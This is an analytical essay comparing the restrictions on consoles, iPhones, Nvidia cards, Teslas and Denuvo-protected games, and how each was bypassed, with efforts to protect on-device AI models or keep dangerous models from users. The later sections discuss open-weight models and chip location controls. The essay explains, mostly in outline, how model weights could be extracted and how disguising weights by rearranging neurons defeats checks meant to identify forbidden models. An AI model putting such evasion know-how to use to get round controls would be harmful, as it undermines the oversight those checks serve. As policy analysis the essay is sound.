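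The first Nintendo Switch also had a flaw in its boot ROM, and its restrictions lasted only 13 months. Nintendo launched the console in March 2017. On 23 April 2018 Kate Temkin, who belonged to a group studying the Switch, released working code that exploited the flaw, according to The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018). MITRE's *Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust* explains that Nintendo could fix it only in newly made consoles. Every Switch already on sale had the flaw, and Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds ‘unpatchable’ vulnerability in Nintendo Switch consoles* (2018) adds that using it required physical access. Owners have that access, so the requirement protects them from strangers without stopping them from bypassing Nintendo's restrictions.

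Sony's PlayStation 5 had been on sale for almost six years when its first big jailbreak appeared in September 2026. Barr (2026), in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End*, writes that the jailbreak was easy to obtain and gave practically any PlayStation 5 free access to whole libraries of games. Sony has been releasing updates since then, including two within a few days in October.

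A security researcher jailbroke Nintendo's Switch 2 in October, 16 months after its release, using only software. The researcher then added new characters to *Mario Kart World*, according to *Nintendo Switch 2* (Z0RN, 2026). *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports that OpenAI's programming assistant Codex helped, and that ordinary owners cannot repeat the jailbreak with one click. Nintendo has a better chance of fixing this flaw than the one in the first Switch, because it can update a console's software after selling it.

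### iPhones with a permanent flaw

On 27 September 2019 a researcher using the name axi0mX published a boot ROM flaw in every iPhone from the 4S to the X. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) put the number of affected Apple devices in the hundreds of millions. The 4S had gone on sale in 2011 and the X in November 2017, so the flaw had stayed private for almost eight years on the oldest model and almost two on the newest. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, confirmed that no update could remove the flaw.

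Apple had already fixed the flaw in the newer chips used in the iPhone XS, XR and 11, according to Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), but it was still selling the vulnerable iPhone 8. The previous public flaw of this kind appeared in 2010, which suggests mistakes in such a small and carefully checked program are rare.

The flaw was permanent, but a jailbreak that used it lasted only until the phone restarted. The owner then had to connect the phone to a computer and repeat the process. The published code was only a starting point for a jailbreak, and *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* (Schneier, 2019) quotes an assessment that an ordinary person would find the exploit extremely difficult to use.

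None of these phones can run Apple Intelligence, so the flaw does not expose Apple's built-in language model. But it may expose models inside other companies' apps. A developer whose app still supports the iPhone X sends its encrypted model to phones whose owners may be able to take control of the operating system, and the developer cannot repair those phones. Some known flaws in newer iPhones, such as one that in 2024 let people switch on Apple Intelligence early, are in ordinary software, which Apple can repair.

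### Nvidia's limit on mining

Nvidia tried to restrict cryptocurrency mining on graphics cards that people had bought. Mining earns digital coins by doing vast numbers of repetitive calculations. In 2021 gamers could hardly find Nvidia's cards, partly because miners were buying them. When Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 on 25 February that year, it cut the card's mining efficiency by about half.

*Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* reported that Chinese miners appeared to have bypassed the limit soon afterwards. Nvidia then undid the first version by releasing a driver without the limit, which TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* describes as inadvertent. Nvidia introduced an improved limit and extended it to most of its range in May 2021.

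Miners gradually got around the new version. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports that one program recovered up to 70% of a card's mining speed. Another used the remaining 30% to mine a second currency at the same time, so the limit evidently detected one particular calculation rather than mining in general. A company would find it harder to make its chips block a particular AI model, because most AI models consist of the same basic operations.

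On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software restored full speed on most of the restricted cards, The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported the next day. An earlier program advertised as doing the same had turned out to be malware, but TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* reports that several outlets tested NiceHash's software and found that it worked. Two cards with a later version of the limit stayed restricted slightly longer, until NiceHash unlocked 90% of their speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

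The improved limit lasted about a year before it failed completely. Nvidia had no good way to restore it, because a card used only for mining does not need new drivers and never has to contact Nvidia.

The limit still had some effect. In September 2022 Ethereum, the most profitable currency to mine on these cards, switched to a system that needs no mining. The improved limit had then applied for 16 months, and miners got less from each card for the first 12, before a full bypass appeared. The published record does not show how many cards reached gamers as a result. Card prices had been falling since at least the beginning of 2022, but when the full bypass appeared, PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* still described players waiting for the market to recover.

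### Tesla's computers

Tesla charges owners to unlock some features already built into their cars. In August 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin showed that they could take control of the entertainment computer in all recent Tesla models. According to HKCERT (2023), Hong Kong's computer emergency team, the researchers could switch on seat heating and faster acceleration, which owners normally have to pay for. They also extracted the secret key that the car uses to identify itself to Tesla's service network. This key is similar to the attestation keys that other researchers later extracted from server processors.

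A second TU Berlin project that year is more like extracting an AI model, because it involved the computer behind Autopilot, Tesla's driving assistant. That computer holds the machine-learning models that interpret images from the car's cameras. According to the researchers' summary for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, the computer's security protects the code and models from competitors but also keeps outsiders from data they may need, such as recordings from before an accident.

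Three doctoral students bought an Autopilot circuit board from a scrap dealer and spent a few hundred euros on tools, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla’s autopilot mode*. They were able to extract any code or user data they wanted, including cryptographic keys and a video that the car's previous owner had deleted. SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'* says that this let them reconstruct how the system works, and that all Tesla models were thought to be vulnerable. Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart* reports that they told Tesla, then presented the work in Hamburg in December 2023.

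Judged only by what they spent, they would count as amateurs on RAND's scale of attackers, but their training and university laboratory would put them above that level. Money alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard such an attack is.

Copying the files off the board also would not give a rival a self-driving car. Tesla's models are designed for images from Tesla's own cameras and run on its own computer, so a rival would have to rebuild much of the system around them. A rival might learn more from studying how the models work than from running them.

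### What a few weeks are worth

Many game publishers pay for Denuvo, software from an Austrian company of the same name, to delay cracks, which remove a PC game's copy protection. The economist William Volckmann compared 86 Denuvo games released between 2014 and 2022 on Steam, the main online shop for PC games. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, he found that a crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks cost about 5%. After 12 weeks the loss was close to zero.

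By those estimates, a game that would have earned $40 million uncracked loses $8 million if it is cracked in the first week and $2 million if it is cracked after six weeks. Preventing a crack for six weeks is therefore worth $6 million, minus Denuvo's fee, even if the protection then fails completely. According to Heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*, Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after about three months with little loss.

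The estimates have two weak points. Publishers do not release weekly sales, so Volckmann inferred them from user reviews and player counts. The comparison also assumes that the date of a crack is more or less random. If crackers go after the most popular games first, games cracked early will also be more popular than the others.

A six-week delay would be worth much less to a phone maker, because it uses an AI model until the next one is ready and does not earn most of the model's revenue in the first few weeks.

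At the end of 2025, pirates developed a way to bypass Denuvo that worked on many games. *Resident Evil Requiem* came out on 27 February 2026, and a pirated copy was online within hours, according to TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks*. In April, The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Now Been Bypassed on Every Non-VR PC Game* reported that only virtual-reality games had not been bypassed. Pirates could get *Pragmata* before its official release. Denuvo's parent company, Irdeto, promised a countermeasure.

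Players had to turn off some of Windows' security features to use the general bypass, which gave publishers some relief. DSOGaming's reviewer would not do that for any game. A proper crack removes Denuvo from the game without changing Windows, and an anonymous programmer called voices38 took about six weeks to make one for *Resident Evil Requiem*. How much the publisher lost therefore depends on how many pirates were willing to risk using the bypass in the meantime, and nobody has measured that number.

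Some older games went much longer without a proper crack. *Persona 3 Reload*, released in February 2024, got one only in September 2026, after 31 months, and DSOGaming reports waits of about two years for two others. These waits are not a good measure of Denuvo's strength, because very few people could make such cracks and they may have chosen to work on other games first.

### Anti-circumvention law

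Many countries make it illegal to break a digital lock, even if no one then copies what it protects. In the US, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 prohibits getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately prohibits supplying tools for doing so. The law applies even if the lock is weak. US officials review exceptions every three years, and past exceptions have covered jailbreaking a phone and some security research. The European Union has similar rules.

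Denuvo used this law on 14 September 2026, when it sued voices38 in California over cracks for 26 games. It asked for damages and an order covering past, present and future games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Within two weeks the group behind the general bypass had disbanded, and one member cited the legal danger, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026).

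The person Denuvo had sued, voices38, wrote on Reddit, "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal." Denuvo did not know who voices38 was, and *Denuvo gegen Voices38* (Frank, 2026) reports that the court allowed only nine of the 46 requests for data that Denuvo had originally wanted to make. The answers did not identify voices38. *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that Reddit refused to help, that the chat service Discord had too little information, and that voices38 deleted a Steam account on the day the court approved the requests. On 26 November, with new cracks still appearing, Denuvo asked for more time, until 15 March.

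Fear of legal action drove off a group that Denuvo had not sued, but the person Denuvo did sue has so far not stopped. A rival company that sold a product built on a stolen AI model would at least be easier to find.

It is less clear how well the DMCA would protect a model's weights, because the law covers locks on copyrighted works. The app around a model is normally copyrighted, but courts have not settled whether the weights are, since a training process produces them automatically. A company might have to rely on trade-secret law or its contract with the user.

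### Bans from online services

Makers also enforce their rules through their own servers. A Switch owner caught cheating can lose access to online play, according to Virsec's *EctNews Network, April 25, 2018, with comments by Willy Leichter* (2018). Sony's approach is milder. A PlayStation 5 can use online features only if its owner installs the latest update, which closes the flaw the jailbreak depended on.

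A banned console can generally still play games from discs or cartridges, and games already stored on it, as long as they don't need the maker's servers. A jailbroken one can also run unapproved software. The owner loses online multiplayer, the online shop and new updates, and perhaps purchases tied to the banned account or machine. That is most of the console's value for someone who mainly plays with friends over the internet, but someone who collects pirated single-player games may hardly notice.

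Similarly, the owner of a phone with altered software might lose access to the company's cloud model but still be able to use the model stored on the phone.

### What the longer-lasting restrictions had in common

| Restriction | On sale from | Bypass | Time | Could the maker repair devices already sold? | Could other owners repeat the bypass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox One, 2013 model | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12 years 4 months | No | With difficulty, one console at a time |
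| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | September 2026 | 5 years 10 months | Yes, if the owner updates | Yes, easily |
| iPhone X | November 2017 | September 2019 | Almost 2 years | No | Yes, again after each restart |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | October 2026 | 16 months | Probably | Not easily so far |
| First Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months | No | Yes, one console at a time |
| Nvidia's improved mining limit | May 2021 | May 2022 | 12 months | Only if the owner updates | Yes, by download |
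| Denuvo in *Resident Evil Requiem* | February 2026 | February 2026 | Hours | Not for copies already made | Yes, by download |

Of the consoles in this table, the Xbox One and the first Switch differ most in how long they lasted before the first serious break. Both eventually proved to have a boot ROM flaw that the maker could not repair, so repairable software doesn't explain the difference. It does explain what happened after the first break, when Microsoft closed the 2024 flaw in the Xbox but Nintendo could not fix millions of its consoles.

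How long a restriction lasted depended more on what people gained by breaking it. Nintendo sells popular games that run only on its own consoles, so hacking a Switch gave pirates games they could not get elsewhere. Most Xbox One games also came out for PCs, where piracy was easier, so pirates had less reason to hack the console. People had the strongest incentive to remove Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, because doing so earned money for those who removed it and for everyone who used their software.

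The Xbox One's developer mode probably also helped. Many of the people skilled enough to break a console do it to run their own programs, which this mode officially allows. The flaw published in 2024 gave owners little beyond what they could already do in this mode. Microsoft seems to be extending the idea. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes a new division called Xbox Labs and predicts that Microsoft will benefit from welcoming people who modify games. Apple and Google may benefit similarly from letting app developers use their built-in language models through an API, since developers who can already use a model have less reason to break into the phone for it.

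But the Xbox One was well engineered, offered attackers little reward and gave people a legitimate alternative to hacking it. All three helped its protection last twelve years, and a single console can't show how much each contributed. Citing it as proof that hardware protection works therefore gives the engineering too much credit.

Restrictions on new devices may also fail sooner than those on older devices did. Barr argues that AI tools now let people with little programming skill break into their gadgets, and AI reportedly helped a skilled person break into the Switch 2. Two consoles in two months do not establish a trend, and console makers can use the same tools to look for flaws before release. Still, most of the times in the table come from a period when attackers did not have AI to help them.

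### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Someone who breaks into a console usually still wants something from its maker, such as new games or online play. This gives the maker another chance to enforce its restrictions, and Microsoft's changing keys, Sony's required updates and Nintendo's bans all depend on it. A copied AI model needs no further contact with the company that trained it, and will work equally well in five years on a computer that has never been connected to the internet.

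Someone who had broken the protection on the current model would still have that model, but changing the keys with each version would protect the next one if the flaw they used had been fixed by then.

New hardware also helps a console maker more than it helps the owner of a secret. If a company corrects a flaw in its new phones, and a quarter of the owners of old phones replace them each year, the share of those owners who still have a vulnerable phone after four years is

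0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32, or 32%.

Two-thirds of the people who could have evaded an eligibility check no longer can, so the check is steadily becoming more effective. But a model that still runs on the old phones is no better protected from copying, because one remaining phone is enough to copy it.

AI companies have one advantage over game companies, which is that few people have a motive to extract a model from a phone. Crackers become famous because millions of people will play a pirated game on the evening it appears. Most phone owners have no use for a file of weights, since they already have the model and can use it for free. Many of the app models that researchers copied had no lock to break. Nobody yet knows how long a well-built lock would last on a model that many people wanted.

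## Does restricting one model matter when others can be downloaded?

Whether restricting one model matters depends on the purpose of the restriction. A company can still protect its property when people can download comparable models for free, because it only needs to keep its own work out of other companies' products. But if the aim is to stop people from getting a capability, restricting one model doesn't help once they can download another with the same capability for free. Useful free models already run on phones, and better ones run on gaming computers.

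### Property and capability

Suppose a firm has spent years photographing diseased crops and sells farmers an app that identifies each disease. A free general-purpose model may do the same job, but less well. If technical barriers stop a rival from copying the firm's model, the rival has to take its own photographs, make do with the free model or buy a licence. That is all the firm wanted, even if it loses some sales to the free model through ordinary competition.

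A dangerous capability is different because a person who wants to do harm can use any model they can get. A lock withholds only the difference:

capability withheld = capability of the locked model − capability of the best model available without it

If a locked model could complete 60% of the steps in some harmful project and the best freely downloadable model could complete 50%, even a perfect lock would reduce the share a user could complete by only 10 percentage points. Once a downloadable model reaches 60%, the lock makes no difference to that share, though it protects the company's property as well as before.

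Restricting the small models built into phones and computers already makes almost no difference. Google keeps Gemini Nano inside a protected Android service, but it also gives away Gemma 4, a model family that includes two designed for phones. Microsoft's next Windows model is public too.

### What runs on a phone

The two small Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, are named for the roughly 2 billion and 4 billion weights they use during inference. According to Google's *Gemma 4*, they run completely offline on phones. Compressed, E2B takes up about 1.3 GB and E4B about 2.5 GB, according to The Decoder. Their licence allows commercial use.

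Published memory requirements vary. InfoQ's *Google Released Gemma 4 with a Focus on Local-First, On-Device AI Inference* (2026) lists 8 GB of memory for E2B and 12 GB for E4B. Those figures presumably describe the whole machine, because Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Google Pushes Multimodal AI Further Onto Edge Devices with Gemma 4* reports Google's statement that E2B can run in under 1.5 GB on some devices. The small Gemma models also run on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a bank card, where they generate 7.6 tokens a second, according to Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4*.

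Larger models can fit on a phone if each weight takes up less space. The memory needed for the weights is

number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

The division by 8 is there because a byte is 8 bits. For a model with 27 billion weights:

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Smallest typical device that could hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | A computer with several graphics cards or very large shared memory |
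| 8 | 27 GB | A graphics card with 32 GB |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | A graphics card with 16 GB, with little room to spare |
| 1 | 3.4 GB | A high-end phone |

The start-up PrismML has released a model at the bottom of this table, Bonsai 27B. It has 27.8 billion weights, and in its smallest version each weight can take only two values. PrismML reports that this version generates 11 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro. The Decoder gives its size as 3.9 GB, or 1.12 bits per weight. The 0.12 bits beyond the first are probably scaling factors that groups of weights share, since one 16-bit factor for every 128 weights would add 0.125 bits.

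PrismML's compressed model leaves little memory to spare even on an expensive phone. PrismML told The Decoder that an iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets a single app use only about 6 GB, which has to hold both the model and the data it stores about the conversation so far. Quartz's *PrismML says it compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from 54GB to under 4GB* lists the iPhone 15 as the minimum. That phone has 6 GB in total, so if an app gets about half of that, the model would not fit.

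Compression also makes the model worse. PrismML says the smallest version keeps over 90% of the original's benchmark performance, and a slightly larger one, with three possible values per weight, keeps over 95%. Quartz reports that factual knowledge suffers before reasoning and programming do. Answers can be slow too. At 11 tokens a second, a 400-token answer takes about 36 seconds. If the model first writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about six minutes to begin.

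Nobody can recall downloaded copies of Bonsai 27B, either. PrismML offers the weights under the same kind of permissive licence as Gemma 4, according to *Announcing Bonsai 27B*. The smallest version takes just over five minutes to download at 100 megabits per second.

### How far home computers trail the frontier

A gaming graphics card can run larger models, or the same ones with less compression. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* lists versions with 12, 26 and 31 billion weights as optimised for consumer cards. At 4 bits each, the largest version's weights take up 15.5 GB, about half the memory of an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card.

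The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that anyone with a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as capable as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared models that fit on the card with earlier frontier models on four measures: a test of graduate-level science questions, a broad test of knowledge, an index that combines several benchmarks, and a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

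If that lag has not changed, a gaming computer in December 2026 can run models as capable as the best ones from some point between December 2025 and June 2026. But the estimate is more than a year old, and AI has moved quickly since. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

Open-weight models are closer to the frontier when size isn't limited, but the largest need far more memory than a home computer has. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put their average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An individual can rent a server to run one of the largest models.

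These averages may make open models look closer to the best closed models than they are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models* cites tests that show a wider gap. METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, found that the Chinese open model Kimi K2 was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in November 2025, roughly nine months after Anthropic released that model. In a US government evaluation the commenter cites, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 46%, against 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5.

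So a lock on the very best closed models does still withhold something. A lock on a phone-sized model mostly protects property.

### Blocking apps and websites

A government or device maker might instead try to keep unapproved models away from users. The best-known attempts concern DeepSeek, whose chatbot app topped the download charts in January 2025. Italy's data-protection authority asked the company what it did with personal data, found the answer inadequate, and on 30 January ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in mid-February after the privacy regulator raised similar concerns, and resumed them in late April.

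Removing DeepSeek's app from the official app stores in South Korea stopped most new installations, since few people get phone apps anywhere else. The app stayed on phones that already had it, and South Koreans could still use DeepSeek's website.

The removals also didn't affect the weights of R1, DeepSeek's main reasoning model, which the company had published days before the Italian order. On 29 January, Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service and announced that it would bring smaller versions to Copilot+ PCs. A copy of R1 running on someone's own computer sends nothing to DeepSeek, so it doesn't raise the regulators' main worry. The blocks therefore did much of what the regulators wanted, though they would have done almost nothing to keep R1's abilities from Italians or South Koreans.

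Blocking the sites that distribute weights is a more direct approach. China has blocked Hugging Face, the largest such site, since 2023. Chinese developers turned to domestic alternatives such as Alibaba's ModelScope, while Chinese companies still publish their own models on Hugging Face for users elsewhere. The block gives the Chinese authorities more influence over which models are easy to find, but users there can still get many capable ones. In July 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, blocked visitors from the UK, citing the cost of complying with the country's Online Safety Act, but this did not affect copies that people there had already saved.

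Restrictions on access to a model may fail quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it approved, and about a week later someone posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta sent removal requests to websites that carried copies, but a file-sharing network has no owner who can take a file down, and anyone with a copy can share it.

### Tighter rules on installing apps

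Phone makers decide which apps their customers can easily install, and the rules on Android are getting stricter. In August 2025 Google announced that certified Android phones would block apps from developers who had not verified their identity, starting in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026. After complaints, it promised experienced users a way to install such apps.

This rule is meant to make it harder for criminals to spread malicious apps anonymously. It checks who made an app, but not which models the app can run. Google itself publishes an app, AI Edge Gallery, that downloads Gemma 4 and runs it on Android phones and iPhones.

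Apple reviews nearly all the apps its customers install on iPhones, so it could reject every app that lets users load a model of their own choice. Most iPhone owners would then have no easy way to run one. Apple would have to write the rule carefully to avoid banning translation, photography and dictation apps, which also contain models. The restriction would do little for public safety if the same person could run the same model on a laptop, where owners can generally install whatever they like.

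### Why a device can't easily recognise a forbidden model

If a law required every computer to refuse certain models, the simplest check would compare each file's hash with a list of forbidden hashes. This would catch only exact copies. People compress, retrain and convert popular models for ordinary reasons, so a single model soon exists as thousands of different files.

A better check would ignore small changes and compare the weights themselves. But very different lists of weights can make up the same model. The order of the neurons within a layer, for example, is arbitrary. If someone rearranges them and reorders the next layer's weights to match, every answer stays the same. A layer of 1,000 neurons has

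1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 ≈ 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷

possible orders. Software can undo a simple rearrangement by matching up similar neurons, as attackers did with the disguises that some researchers designed for protected hardware. Here, however, the roles are reversed. The device's owner is hiding the model, and the company or government is trying to identify it. An owner who also retrains the model makes it harder still to say whether the result is the forbidden model or a new one.

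The processor has even less information for identifying a restricted model. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, as do many tasks in photo editing, scientific simulation and permitted AI. The sizes of the tables can hint at the model's design, but they are the same for a harmless model and a dangerous one trained from the same starting point. Miners got past Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining even though it only had to detect one kind of calculation.

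The device could also test a model's behavior by asking it questions before letting the user run it. Even a good test would produce many false alarms if few people used forbidden models. Suppose 100 million computers run some model, and 10,000 of them run a forbidden one. A test that catches 99% of forbidden models and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would find 9,900 real cases and raise almost 100,000 false alarms, so about 10 of every 11 people it flagged would have done nothing wrong.

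Device makers could block models without having to recognize them by allowing only approved software to run, as games consoles do. But they would have to approve every program, not just models, because any program that can do arithmetic can run a model, if slowly. A computer with that restriction would no longer be general-purpose, and people who write their own software would probably refuse to buy it. Computers already in use would not have the restriction.

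### Controls built into chips

US lawmakers are close to requiring a control on AI chips that checks where a chip is, not which model it runs. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to catch Nvidia's best chips being smuggled to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the agency responsible for export controls has too few resources to track chips through long supply chains.

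One proposed way to check a chip's location is to have it exchange messages with a trusted server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 200 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther from the server. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to reply from a different machine near the server, using the chip's secret key. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from the research centre CSET that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, even when nobody cheats. That is accurate enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in mainland China.

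*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June, would not cover consumer devices such as phones, laptops and gaming cards like the RTX 5090. It applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centres, and excludes ordinary central processors and any chips inside the United States. It does not direct the government to require a "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely, or any location check that needs changes to the hardware. Regular inspections or signed declarations from a trusted US company could satisfy it instead of electronic tracking.

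The bill was not yet law on 4 December 2026, but it had good prospects. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version in March. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including the chip measures in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century.

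Huizenga's text gives the Commerce Department a year to require the first mechanisms. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) calculates from the similar March version that stronger ones might not be required until about four years after the bill passes. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that inspections need only be "periodic", which could give a smuggler time to move chips back before an inspector arrives.

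Nvidia's main public objection has been about security. In August 2025 its chief security officer argued that building kill switches and back doors into chips would give hackers and hostile states a way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law opposes the bill on related grounds, arguing that location checks would create new weaknesses in the systems that depend on these chips. The security objection is serious for a kill switch, because anyone who stole the means of operating it could disable many computers at once. It is weaker for a check that only reports a location, and weaker still for an inspector counting chips.

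The industry has also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for confirmation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, complains that trade associations want proof that the technology works worldwide before anyone may require it.

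Nvidia has since moved somewhat closer to the position of the bill's supporters. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Three days earlier, Nvidia had said it would require firms outside the US that rent out AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News.

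Even if controls on data-centre chips work perfectly, they will not affect a person running Gemma 4 on a laptop. They could still affect which models people can download in future. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, and a shortage of chips could slow down their next ones, but it can't affect the weights they have already published.

### What most people use

The argument so far applies to determined people, who are a small minority. Most people use the assistant that came with their phone or the chatbot their friends use, and don't compare models on Hugging Face. A company's restrictions and safety filters therefore affect nearly all its users, even when a less restricted model can be downloaded in a few minutes.

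App charts give a rough idea of how popular local models are compared with cloud models. The Decoder reports that AI Edge Gallery rose to fourth among free iPhone productivity apps after Gemma 4 came out, so running a model locally is no longer just for specialists. But the three apps ahead of it, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, all rely on cloud models. The Gemma family has had more than 400 million downloads, but this is a poor measure of how many people use it because one developer may download the same model many times.

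The inconvenience of switching models probably prevents some harm as well. Someone with a passing destructive impulse may give up when a chatbot refuses, while someone with a plan and a few days to spare can set up another model. Copy protection similarly stopped office clerks but not hobbyists. No one knows how many would-be attackers would give up and how many would persist, and for the most serious kinds of harm, even a few who persist are too many.

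The gap between closed and open models matters most for abilities that are new. Suppose a closed model becomes the first that can find a certain kind of software flaw, and that open-weight models can do the same four months later. In the meantime, its developer can give defenders access first. If defenders fix 2% of the remaining flaws each week, the share still open after 17 weeks is

0.98¹⁷ ≈ 0.71, or 71%

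After a year, 35% of the flaws would remain unfixed (0.98⁵² ≈ 0.35). With these invented figures, defenders would fix less than a third of the flaws during a four-month delay and about two-thirds during a one-year delay. The longer delay is closer to Epoch AI's estimate for models on a home computer, but an attacker who can rent a server faces only the shorter one.

The delay also depends on companies that have not promised to wait. An open-weight developer may reach a new ability first, or catch up sooner through distillation. Some dangers also can't be patched the way software can. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, four months might not be enough to develop a vaccine, let alone to make and distribute it.
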